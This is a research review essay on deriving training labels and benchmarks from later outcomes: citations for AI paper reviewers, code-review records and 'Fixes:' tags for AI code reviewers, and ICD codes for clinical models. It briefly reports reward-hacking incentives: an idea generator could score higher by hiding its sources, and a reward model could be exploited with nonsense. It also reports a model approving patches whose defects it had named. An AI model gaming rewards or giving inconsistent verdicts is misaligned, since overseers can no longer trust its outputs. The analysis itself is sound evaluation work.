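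A judge that reads only the finished text may penalize honest scholarship. In a pilot for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a language model treated a citation of earlier work as evidence that the idea lacked originality. An idea generator trained on such a judge's scores would score higher if it hid its sources.

### Turning citing sentences into reviews

Citation contexts can include reasons for a judgment, which citation counts lack. In *EchoReview*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these contexts to train an automatic reviewer. They searched for later papers that cited work accepted at five AI conferences between 2020 and 2022. From each citing paper, they took the sentence containing the reference and the sentences before and after it. The resulting 16,306 samples each pair a cited paper with a list of its strengths and weaknesses.

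GPT-4o classified each citation context as praise, criticism or neutral, discarded the neutral ones and rewrote the rest in the style of a review. It then found passages in the cited paper to support each comment and wrote the reasoning that connects the passages to the comment. A second model, Qwen-max, checked this reasoning against the cited paper.

Labels vary in how much of their content comes from the citing scientist. If a scientist wrote that a method is too slow for large datasets, GPT-4o only rewords that criticism. But Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer nine questions about each citing paper, such as whether it adopts the cited method, and gave it ready-made comments for positive answers. When a paper adopts a method, the comment is "The framework is robust enough to serve as a foundation for downstream tasks." When it reuses the experimental settings or metrics, the comment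 is that they have become a standard benchmark, even if only one paper has reused them. A researcher may adopt a method because the code was easy to install, so in these cases the citing paper is only evidence of use, and the judgment comes from GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many comments came from explicit opinions and how many from citations that merely used the work. Qwen-max's check could not catch a misread citation, because it compared the reasoning with the cited paper and not with the citing sentence. Asking a few hundred citing authors whether the comments match what they meant would measure this error. Even a faithful comment may be slanted, since authors who present a new method have a reason to stress the faults it fixes.

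Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the trained reviewer, which has 7 billion parameters, above larger models, including GPT-5, for comprehensiveness and use of evidence, but below some of them for consistency. The training samples quote the cited paper at every step, which probably helped the reviewer's evidence score, although the researchers told the general models to quote as well.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's criticisms with those of human reviewers on 233 ICLR papers. About 25% of the issues came from both, 20% only from the humans and 55% only from the model. The paper defines these percentages differently, but they add up to 100% for every model tested, so they appear to be shares of all issues. Zhang and colleagues see the model's additional issues as early warnings of problems that emerge only with use, such as poor performance at scale. Some may be, but nobody checked whether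 they were true. In the same comparison with GPT-5, which had no training on citation contexts, 47% of the issues came only from the model.

There is only weak evidence that later citations improve the training data, as they should if the value of citations lies in long experience with a paper. Zhang and colleagues trained a second reviewer using only citing papers from the first 500 days after publication. The grader preferred the version trained with all citations in 52.7% of comparisons. That version was more comprehensive, but the early-citation version was more specific and more consistent.

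### Using citations to correct reviewers

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, used citation counts to look for good papers that reviewers had turned down. Their data cover 20,861 AI papers, including 2,365 that appeared elsewhere after a rejection. They first trained a small model to imitate human reviews, then rewarded it for rating accepted papers in line with their later citations. For a paper with c citations, the target rating is

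t = min(10, c/5)

and the reward for giving it a rating r between 1 and 10 is

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − t| + bonus

where the bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7, and 0 otherwise. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 6 earns 10 and a rating of 8 earns 6.4. For a paper with 200 citations, raising the rating from 6 to 7 lifts the reward from 2.8 to 8.6, mostly through the bonus. The formula makes no allowance for subfield, so it favors papers on topics where researchers cite more.

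Rasool and colleagues tried other rewards on a validation set. They measured the correlation between ratings and later citations, and the share of highly cited rejected papers that the model rated 7 or higher (the "rescue rate").

| Reward | Correlation with citations | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of reviews only) | 0.279 | 4.9% |
| High or low citations only | 0.318 | 5.9% |
| Rank among papers in the same batch | 0.392 | 7.8% |
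| The formula above | 0.461 | 10.2% |

Each step from imitation to the full formula improved both measures, which is fairly good evidence that the model learned something from the citation labels that it could not learn from the reviews. With a rescue rate of 10.2%, it still missed about nine in ten of the highly cited rejected papers. Human reviewers gave only 1.8% of these papers a 7 or higher, but part of the model's advantage comes from rating papers more leniently. On the 1,000 most-cited rejected papers, its ratings averaged 6.08 and the reviewers' averaged 5.11, so more of its ratings would pass a fixed threshold even if it were no better at telling papers apart.

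The main results are less convincing than these comparisons. On the 1,000 most-cited papers, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with citations, against 0.492 for the reviewers. Over all 2,365 papers, the model's correlation fell to 0.612. The narrower range of citations among the 1,000 should have lowered the correlation there, though Rasool and colleagues attribute the higher correlation to noise among the less-cited papers. The reviewers' average score was 5.32 for the most-cited tenth of the 1,000 and 5.06 for the least-cited tenth, a difference so small that it is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.492.

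Among accepted papers, the model's correlation was only 0.427. The appendix says that a comparison with other systems also used accepted papers, yet the model's correlation there is again 0.776. DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained on citations, scored 0.748 in that comparison, so the specialized model's lead is small even in the published figures.

Prior exposure may explain some of the cases where the trained model scored a highly cited paper higher than reviewers did. The most prominent case is MMBench, a test for models that interpret images, which reviewers scored at 5.25 and the trained model at 7.70. MMBench was submitted to ICLR in 2023 and has since received 1,618 citations. The model that Rasool and colleagues started from came out in 2024, so its training data may have included papers that used MMBench.

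### Community judgment and individual taste

A citation count combines a whole field's judgments into one number, but researchers often want different things from research. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate individual researchers' preferences from the field's overall judgment. Hindsight is "privileged" because the system can use it only during training.

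A student model scores a research proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, using only what was known when the proposal was made. A teacher model is also given information about what happened later, such as results, follow-up papers and citations. Where the student's scores were wrong, the teacher revises the student's written scoring rules and notes. For example, if the student gave an unsupported claim a high novelty score, the teacher might require stronger evidence for high novelty scores. The system rejects revisions that reveal the outcome and keeps the others only if they improve predictions on new cases.

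The system then predicts which of two proposals people would prefer by weighting the differences between their scores, with extra rules for particular situations. It first learns weights and rules for the whole community, then uses 15 choices to adjust them to one researcher.

Seven quantum-algorithm researchers tested it by making ten further choices each. The community version alone had a confidence-weighted accuracy of 0.680, where 1 means predicting every choice correctly. Personal adjustment raised this to 0.693, equivalent to about one more correct prediction out of 70. This average gain is too small to prove much. Better evidence for individual models comes from two researchers who made opposite choices between the same proposals, since a single community ranking must be wrong about one of them.

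When Fan and colleagues used Tong and colleagues' citation-trained judge as the community version, the score after the same personal adjustment was 0.644, compared with 0.680 for their own version. The lower score may mean that citations are a poor guide to what quantum researchers want to work on, but the difference is only three or four choices. Fan and colleagues' community labels came from a panel of language models that had seen the later evidence, not from a community of researchers. The score of 0.680 is the main sign that the panel's preferences resemble those of real researchers.

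### What a citation count leaves out

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the total citations it can expect over all future years, but their labels use the citations it had when they collected the data. They collected the data for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest were about 18 months old. Suppose one paper gains 40 citations in its first two years and two a year after that, while another gains ten and then 20 a year. The first paper leads after two years, but after five the second leads by 70 to 46. A judge trained on the early counts learns to prefer the first kind of paper. Tong and colleagues suggest modeling how citations grow over time. Waiting longer would also help, but the labels would then reflect what the field valued years ago.

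Citation counts are weak evidence of whether a paper is correct. A false result can gather citations from people who refute it, and scientists keep citing papers after journals retract them. Even accurate citations often reflect usefulness more than discovery. In one of Tong and colleagues' test pairs, a software library for three-dimensional data has more citations than a paper that introduces a new method for processing such data, probably because everyone who uses the library cites it. The library is a real contribution, but a judge trained on such pairs may not recognize a brilliant paper that few people can build on.

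Authors can also inflate their citation counts by citing themselves or trading citations with colleagues. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Rasool and colleagues report removing self-citations. Rasool and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could encourage researchers to chase citations. Zhang and colleagues expect automatic reviewers trained on citation contexts to favor mainstream work and prestigious institutions unless people check them.

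All three groups reply that their systems should assist human judgment rather than replace it. Rasool and colleagues add that citations remain the most widely accepted numerical measure of impact in AI. The first point is a reasonable defense of a tool for editors, who can read a paper themselves before acting on its predicted citations. It does not cover Tong and colleagues' idea generator, which learned from the judge's predictions with no person checking the ideas.

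## Code review, merge decisions and bug-fix tags

Software projects also keep early and late judgments of the same work, and the late ones are more specific than a citation. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, which includes a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Reviewers comment on the diff, and the author revises it. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the change into the code or rejects it. If a bug turns up later, the programmer who fixes it may record which change caused it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, this record is a standard line beginning "Fixes:" that gives the identifier of the faulty commit (a recorded change to the code).

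| Record | Who makes it | When | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review comment | A reviewer | Before the merge | A problem, question or preference about particular lines |
| Merge decision | A maintainer | At the end of the review | Whether the final version is good enough for the project |
| "Fixes:" tag | The programmer who repairs a bug | Days to years after the merge | That an earlier commit introduced this bug |

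The same change can receive critical comments, be merged, and be named in a bug fix's "Fixes:" tag two years later without these records conflicting. The merge decision applies only to the final version, so a change that needed four rounds of criticism gets the same label as one the maintainer accepted immediately. A pull request may go unmerged because it was bad, because its author lost interest, or because somebody else solved the problem first.

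### What review comments contain

Much of the research on review comments uses one collection of about 176,600 examples from public GitHub projects. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes it as the largest public dataset of code reviews. Each example contains the submitted code, one reviewer's comment and the revised code.

Many of these entries make poor labels. *Code Review Automation* (2024) reports that about 25% of the entries inspected in mined datasets were noise, even though the datasets' builders had already tried to remove bot comments and comments that led to no change. *CodeReviewQA* (2025) divides the bad entries into four types: comments that even a person cannot understand, comments that ask for no change, comments that the code's author ignored, and comments that the mining program attached to the wrong code.

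Other comments make sense but don't report a problem. *DeepCRCEval* (2024) found that only 39% of comments in the large collection concern a defect or a possible improvement, compared with 64% in another widely used dataset. In the large collection, 46% of comments are questions, and 54% depend on code outside the accompanying excerpt. A question can be the most useful comment in a review if it makes the author notice a mistake, but a model can't learn from the question what the mistake was. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of AI projects now write fewer comments per line of code, so newer comments may also be sparser.

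The comments also cover some kinds of problem much better than others. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that complex problems are rare in the mined data. Models trained on it therefore do best on simple refactoring, which tidies code without changing what it does, and badly on bugs. Earlier systems typically recognized fewer than 5% of the cases that called for a bug fix. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each type of problem and recognized 21.7% of these cases, compared with 60.2% of cases over all types. Collecting more comments from the same sources would probably produce the same mix.

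### Turning comments into rewards

In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) used the large collection for reinforcement learning. To build their system, CoRAL, they first trained CodeLlama-7B, an open model for code, to imitate the human comments. Imitation training penalizes a good comment that uses different words. For example, one human reviewer asked, "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?" A model that recommended initializing the variable before the loop would make the same point but share few of the words.

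CoRAL's second phase therefore rewards the content of a comment, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues tried two ways of scoring it. One measures how similar the generated comment is in meaning to the human one. A separate model converts each comment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the reward is higher the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

The alternative is to test whether the comment leads to the right edit. A second CodeLlama model, trained to revise code in response to comments, receives the submitted code and the generated comment. The reward depends on how closely its edit matches the revision that the programmer really made. In both versions, the full reward is

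R = s − λD

where s is the score, D measures how far the model's word choices have drifted from those it learned by imitation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model might learn to write nonsense that scores well.

Rewarding successful edits worked best, raising the average edit score from 0.77 to 0.84. It also brought the comments closer to the human wording. The median score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of shared phrases, was 8.67, compared with 7.68 with the similarity reward and 7.05 after imitation alone. Overlap was low in every version. OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as judge, chose CoRAL's comment over the imitation-trained model's in 70% of 1,000 pairs and the reverse in 25%. In a check on 100 pairs, o3-mini and a human made the same choice 76% of the time.

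Both rewards treat what the humans did as the right answer. A model's comment that identifies a different, worse bug earns little reward, because the programmer's revision did not fix that bug. Every training example is also code that a reviewer commented on and the programmer then revised. These are selective labels, so the model is never trained on code that a reviewer was right to leave alone.

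### Measuring models against human reviewers

Developers can also use human comments as the answer key for a benchmark. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 projects with a record of careful reviewing. Each has at least two substantive human comments, and Kumar excluded pull requests reviewed largely by AI tools. A judge model, GPT-5.2, labels each comment from the tested model "confirmed" if it raises the same issue as a human comment, "plausible" if it makes a correct observation that no human made, and "fabricated" if it is false or refers to code that was not in the prompt.

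Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests in March 2026. With little more than the diff and a short summary as input, the models found between 21% (GPT-4o-mini) and 31% (DeepSeek V3) of the issues that humans had raised. The paper's abstract gives the range as 15% to 31%, but the lowest figure in its results table is 21%. Between 19% and 42% of the models' comments were fabricated.

All eight models scored lower when Kumar added surrounding code and information about the project's tests. Kumar attributes this to the extra material drawing the models' attention away from the changed lines. However, each prompt held only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the program that built the prompts dropped whole files that did not fit. The average pull request adds 218 lines, so some of the code that the reviewers criticized may have been missing from the prompts.

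The 31% is also hard to interpret without a human score. Based on earlier research, Kumar assumes that a second human reviewer might find 50% to 70% of the same issues. But if code reviewers overlap as little as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021 (34%), the best models were close to the human level on this measure.

A model may also match few human comments because it makes different, valid points. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from c-CRAB, a benchmark that turns human comments into tests. Each test fails on the submitted code and passes once the code's author has addressed the comment. A review tool comments on the submitted code, a coding agent revises the code in response, and the test checks whether the revision fixes the problem the human raised.

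Of the four tools tested, Claude Code solved the most problems (32.1%) and Codex the fewest (20.1%). Between them, they solved 41.5%. Yet when two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests, they judged 84% useful. Kumar's scoring allows for this too, since it does not count "plausible" comments as errors.

c-CRAB also often requires the human reviewer's own solution. About 82% of its tests inspect the text of the revised code instead of running it. In one case, a reviewer worried that a database field would run out of space and asked for a type of field with no length limit. Claude Code noticed the limit too but suggested raising it, so the revision failed the test. Human reviewers score 100%, but only because Zhang and colleagues discarded every comment that the coding agent could not turn into a passing revision. They also began with 1,313 comments, kept 595 that described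 a checkable problem, and ended with 234, so the benchmark covers a small and unusually concrete part of what reviewers write.

Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble real reviewing more closely. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) follows defects over several rounds of comments and revisions, and the two existing review systems it tests miss many of them. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes a benchmark from GitHub that uses representative pull requests and takes its correct answers from more than one source.

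Results have also improved with newer models. GitHub recently rebuilt its Copilot review tool to combine the findings of several independent AI reviewers. On a $3 budget, mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. These figures are GitHub's own and cover only critical bugs, not everything a reviewer might mention, so they are not directly comparable with Kumar's 31%.

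### Would a maintainer merge it?

When maintainers decide whether to merge a change, they consider things that automated tests don't cover. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, used maintainers' merge decisions to check SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change) for each problem, and the benchmark counts the patch as correct if it passes a set of automated tests.

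For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the problems, written by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers judged each patch without being told who had written it. They either accepted it or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

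The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a merge, so most of the rejected ones were close. Still, a dataset that marks every merged patch as acceptable would contain many that another maintainer would not accept.

METR adjusted each AI model's score by dividing the acceptance rate for its patches by the 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. This is the Rogan and Gladen correction for wrong labels, with a false-negative rate of 32% and a false-positive rate of zero. It therefore assumes that maintainers wrongly send back good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch.

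After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

The standard error of the 24-point gap is 2.7 points, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. METR's averages imply that the gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, so maintainers would still be stricter than the tests. The gap also differed between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect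 either the project's standards or that reviewer's.

METR did not have maintainers review most of the patches that failed the tests, and assumed that maintainers would reject them all. In a check of 27 problems, it found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

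METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do, because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human author would respond to the maintainer's criticisms and try again, and because better prompting might fix many of the problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old problems without the projects' usual automated checks, and may have recognized some of the human patches. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models. Newer models might do better, and maintainers may change their standards as AI writes more of the code.

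Current models have trouble with the same decision as reviewers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches at the highest effort setting in the study, and no model accepted fewer at any setting. Some of these acceptances may have been correct, because for 32 of the 55 patches, the original problem may not require what the stricter test checks.

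Claude Opus 5.5 often described the defect and approved the patch anyway. At high effort, it rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and named the tested defect in 22 of those reviews. It also named the defect in 14 of the 25 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, and anyone who kept only the verdicts would lose those findings. In total, its comments identified the defect in 36 of the 55 patches (65%), but Opus itself and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the comments, and no person checked the classifications.

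### Bugs that somebody had to fix

A "Fixes:" tag records a programmer's later judgment that a particular commit introduced a bug. By then, the programmer has found the bug and understood it well enough to repair it. Kernel developers use the tags to decide which older versions of Linux need the repair, so a wrong tag can cause trouble. To extract a label, a program follows the identifier in the tag to the earlier commit and labels that commit as containing the bug that the repair describes.

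The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* is an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes. It checks in separate stages for problems such as memory leaks, locking errors and security holes, then tries to filter out false alarms. Its developers tested it on the bugs behind the latest 1,000 commits with "Fixes:" tags, and it found 53.6% of them using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The project's announcement, as quoted online by irogers, a developer who has helped the team, describes the set as "completely unfiltered". Many benchmarks, by contrast, leave out bugs that a reviewer could not reasonably detect from the change alone.

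The test includes only bugs that human reviewers missed, so it can't show whether Sashiko is better than them overall, although the Linux Foundation argues that it is "in some sense" already above the human level because it finds some of these bugs. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 bugs before the merge and miss 20, only those 20 can get a tag, and the reviewers score zero on the tagged set however good they are. Sashiko would find about 11 of the 20, which is useful, but the test doesn't measure how many of the other 80 it would catch.

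The tagged commits can't show how often Sashiko raises false alarms either. The Linux Foundation calls this harder to measure and estimates, from "limited manual reviews", that the rate is well within 20%, with most of the doubtful cases in a gray zone. The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether the 20% is a share of Sashiko's reports or of the sound changes it reviews. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a bug and Sashiko finds 27 of them. If 20% of its reports are false, maintainers get about seven false alarms. If it wrongly flags 20% of the sound changes, they get 190, and only 12% of the flagged changes have a bug. The Linux Foundation probably means the share of reports, which would make Sashiko much more useful to maintainers.

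Another objection is that the tags cover only bugs that somebody later found. An untagged commit may contain a bug that nobody has noticed, so it is not a reliable example of clean code. Bugs are also found sooner in code that many people run than in a driver for rare hardware. The 53.6% therefore applies only to bugs that people or testing tools found, and Sashiko's success rate on undiscovered bugs could be higher or lower.

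Undiscovered bugs can also distort the false-positive estimate, because a checker may dismiss a correct report of a bug that nobody knew about. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in 27 reviews where their models rejected patches labeled correct. In most of these reviews, the main complaint was about behavior that the project's official fix shares, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been real defects in both the patch and the official fix.

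Projects that don't use tags need a less direct way to trace a bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from the repairs in SWE-bench and used git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line. It kept a bug only if the repaired lines led back to a single pull request and Claude Opus 4.5 judged that a reviewer could have detected the bug from the code. Of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, 174 remained. This method is probably less accurate than a tag from someone who investigated the bug, because the last commit to change a line may only have reformatted it.

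The best systems in their test, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most serious ones. Sashiko's higher figure does not show that it is a better reviewer, because the projects, models and selection of bugs all differed.

Pereira and colleagues also measured what share of each system's comments were useful. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though 78% of its comments were useful. The high share of useful comments in Zhang and colleagues' sample is therefore weak evidence that those tools catch the bugs that matter. Usefulness is also harder to judge than whether a comment identifies a known bug. When three expert developers labeled 60 reviews from one of the systems, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

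## Diagnosis codes in medical records

Hospital diagnosis codes usually come from medical coders who have read the clinician's notes but never met the patient, unlike "Fixes:" tags, which come from programmers who have studied the bug.

The codes belong to the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization publishes so that countries can count illnesses the same way. According to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, the American version has had 74,879 codes since October 2026. The codes for a heart attack, for example, begin with I21.

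### From the clinician's note to the bill

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor suspects a heart attack and orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Many record systems require a diagnosis with every order, but *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (Kang, Tseng and Wei, 2026) points out that there is no code for a condition that is still under evaluation. The doctor may therefore enter the disease before anyone knows whether the patient has it. Even if the test is normal, the code sometimes stays in her record, and a program that searches the whole record will count her as a heart attack case.

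A diagnosis can also be missing from the codes because it is missing from the notes. If the doctor doesn't recognize a heart attack, the coder has no diagnosis to code. If the doctor treats it but leaves it out of the discharge summary, the coder may miss it, because hospital coding typically relies on that document, as *Upcoding in medicare* explains.

The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by the US federal health agencies CMS and NCHS, allow a coder to assign a diagnosis code if a clinician states that the condition exists, whatever criteria the clinician used. For hospital inpatients, the coder may not report an abnormal test result unless the clinician has indicated that it matters. A coder who sees a high troponin result can ask the doctor about it but cannot add a code for a heart attack without the doctor's diagnosis.

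How coders record an uncertain diagnosis depends on where the patient was treated. If a hospital admits a patient and the doctor writes "probable heart attack" at discharge, the coder must record a heart attack as if it were established. If the patient goes home from the emergency department with the same words in the notes, the coder must instead record something certain, such as chest pain. An extraction rule that combines inpatient and outpatient records will therefore give opposite labels to the same medical opinion.

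The last step is billing. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, pays for most hospital stays by diagnosis-related group, with each group's payment based on what its patients typically cost to treat. In 2019 Medicare had 761 of these groups, formed by dividing 335 basic groups into as many as three levels of severity (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024, *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*). One extra code for a complication or second illness can move a stay to a higher-paying level.

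The billing form can also affect the record. In January 2011, Medicare began accepting more secondary diagnoses per claim. In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) studied 47.9 million hospital stays and found that patients' measured severity of illness rose with the change. The most likely explanation is that the old form had no room for some of their diagnoses.

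### Coronary codes as training labels

*Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI* (Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of these steps for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. The study compared the codes for this condition with the diagnoses that the treating teams had documented for 619,599 adult emergency visits over ten years. It reports the two kinds of error as counts, and the other numbers in the table are calculated from its percentages.

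| | Syndrome in the chart | No syndrome in the chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | about 4,320 | 1,647 | about 5,967 |
| Not coded | 257 | about 613,375 | about 613,632 |
| Total | about 4,577 | about 615,022 | 619,599 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that had the code, was 94.4%. Specificity, the share of other visits that lacked it, was 99.7%. But the positive predictive value was 72.4%, so more than a quarter of the coded visits were not true cases.

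The condition's rarity explains the difference. Fewer than 0.3% of visits without the syndrome got the code, but there were about 615,000 such visits, enough to produce 1,647 false positives. Only 0.7% of all visits were true cases. If 10% of visits had been true cases, the same error rates would give 9,440 true positives and 270 false positives per 100,000 visits, for a positive predictive value of about 97%.

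A group of patients with so many true cases would probably also have a higher false-positive rate. In 80.3% of the false positives, the team had suspected the syndrome and later ruled it out. Doctors on a cardiac ward suspect it much more often than doctors in a general emergency department. If the false-positive rate also rose tenfold, to 3%, the positive predictive value would be 78%.

Some of these false positives could come from codes left over from test orders, and others from the inpatient rule on uncertain diagnoses. In most of the false negatives (86.0%), the team had documented the syndrome but the coder had left it out.

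Only 0.31% of the labels were wrong, but balancing the classes would raise that to about 14%, with nearly all the errors among the positives.

Amponsah and colleagues call the errors systematic and consider the codes suitable for screening models, for which missing a case is worse than a false alarm. *Validation of Acute Coronary Syndrome International Classification of Diseases Codes* (2026), a conference version of the study, explains that their model should identify patients who need an early electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The codes are reasonable labels for that purpose, because patients whose doctors suspected the syndrome probably needed an electrocardiogram even if they turned out not to have it. They would be poor labels for a diagnostic model, because about 1,300 of the positives are patients it should learn to rule out.

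The sensitivity is less certain than the positive predictive value. According to the conference version, which covers a slightly larger set of visits to Stanford's emergency department, the reviewers read the chart of every coded visit but read the charts of uncoded visits only if the patient had raised troponin and a code for coronary artery disease. If 500 of the other uncoded visits, fewer than one in a thousand, were also cases, sensitivity would fall from 94% to 85%.

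The study also checked the codes against the medical team's own diagnosis. If the doctors missed a heart attack and the coder recorded none, the label still counts as correct. The percentages therefore measure how accurately the codes record what the doctors concluded, and a model could match the codes perfectly while repeating the doctors' mistakes.

*ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning* (Whitlock, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results. Among volunteers in All of Us, a US research program that collects health records, 14,875 people had a heart attack code and 23,598 had a troponin result above a clinical threshold. Only 6,531 had both, or 44% of the people with the code and 28% of those with the high result. For Valley fever, a fungal infection, 811 people had the code, 619 had a positive test and only 24 had both.

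Whitlock and colleagues conclude that models trained on such codes are "likely predicting billing labels, not diagnosis". But the figures don't give an error rate for the codes. Troponin also rises in other illnesses, including kidney disease and severe infections, so many of the uncoded patients may not have had heart attacks. Some coded patients may have had their tests at hospitals that did not share the results with All of Us. Laboratory results can reveal cases that doctors missed, but a single test is not enough for a diagnosis.

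### How accuracy varies by condition

Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that checked diagnosis codes against another source. The middle half of results ranged from 44.0% to 91.4% for sensitivity, 90.0% to 99.6% for specificity, and 59.4% to 91.1% for positive predictive value. The coronary codes are therefore better than most at capturing cases, but their positive predictive value is typical.

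At a specificity of 90.0%, most positives for a rare condition would be false. Campbell and colleagues also found that all but two of the studies came from high-income countries, and that researchers have published fewer such studies each year since 2021.

Three other recent checks show how much the accuracy of diagnosis codes depends on the condition. Kang and colleagues reviewed charts at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for 23 chronic conditions. *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues, 2025) checked codes for suicide attempts and other intentional self-harm in Florida. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* (Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues, 2026) studied eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic disease of the esophagus.

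| Condition | Records checked | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 619,599 visits, most without individual review | 72% | 94% | Amponsah and colleagues |
| Hyperthyroidism | about 20 coded patients | 63% | over 80% | Kang and colleagues |
| Osteoporosis | about 20 coded patients | 75% | over 80% | Kang and colleagues |
| Blood cancers | about 20 coded patients | 100% | over 80% | Kang and colleagues |
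| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 200 coded and 200 uncoded patients | 80% | 99% | Bunnell and colleagues |
| Eosinophilic esophagitis | 100 patients | 97% | 86% | Ketchem and colleagues |

The UCLA figures are rough because they are based on only about 20 charts per condition. For osteoporosis, the reported figure was 75%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The causes of error are more informative. Doctors often entered the code for osteoporosis when they ordered a bone scan, or used it for patients with mild bone loss, which has no specific code. Some patients had a code for a substance use disorder because a drug test had detected amphetamines prescribed for their attention deficit disorder.

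A common remedy is to count only patients who have the same code at least twice. At UCLA, this raised the average positive predictive value from 90% to 94% but excluded 38% of the coded patients. The value for osteoporosis stayed at 75%. If a doctor enters the osteoporosis code with every scan order, a patient without the disease who is sent for two scans will get the code twice.

Chart reviews can also overstate the sensitivity of diagnosis codes, because they miss cases that nobody wrote down. Kang and colleagues found sensitivity above 80% for every condition, including premenstrual syndrome. Yet only 0.68% of the women had a code for premenstrual syndrome, while published estimates suggest that about half of women have it. Most of the missing cases were probably never recorded in the charts, so the review could not detect them.

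The 99% sensitivity for self-harm codes comes mostly from how Bunnell and colleagues chose the records. Half of their sample had the code, whereas very few patients in general do. They found two missed cases among the 200 uncoded patients, or 1%. If only 100 of 10,000 patients had the code and the same rates applied, the code would identify about 80 true cases and miss 99, for a sensitivity of about 45%. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because this estimate is based on only two missed cases.

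Bunnell and colleagues then trained neural networks to detect self-harm from clinical notes, using the codes as labels. The networks scored an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that was also labeled by code. If the codes in that test set had the error rates found in the chart review, a model that matched the human reviewers on every patient would have scored about 0.88. The networks had therefore probably learned to reproduce some of the coding errors. They may also have learned to recognize emergency patients in general, because the coded patients had mostly emergency department notes, while the other patients had mostly routine progress notes.

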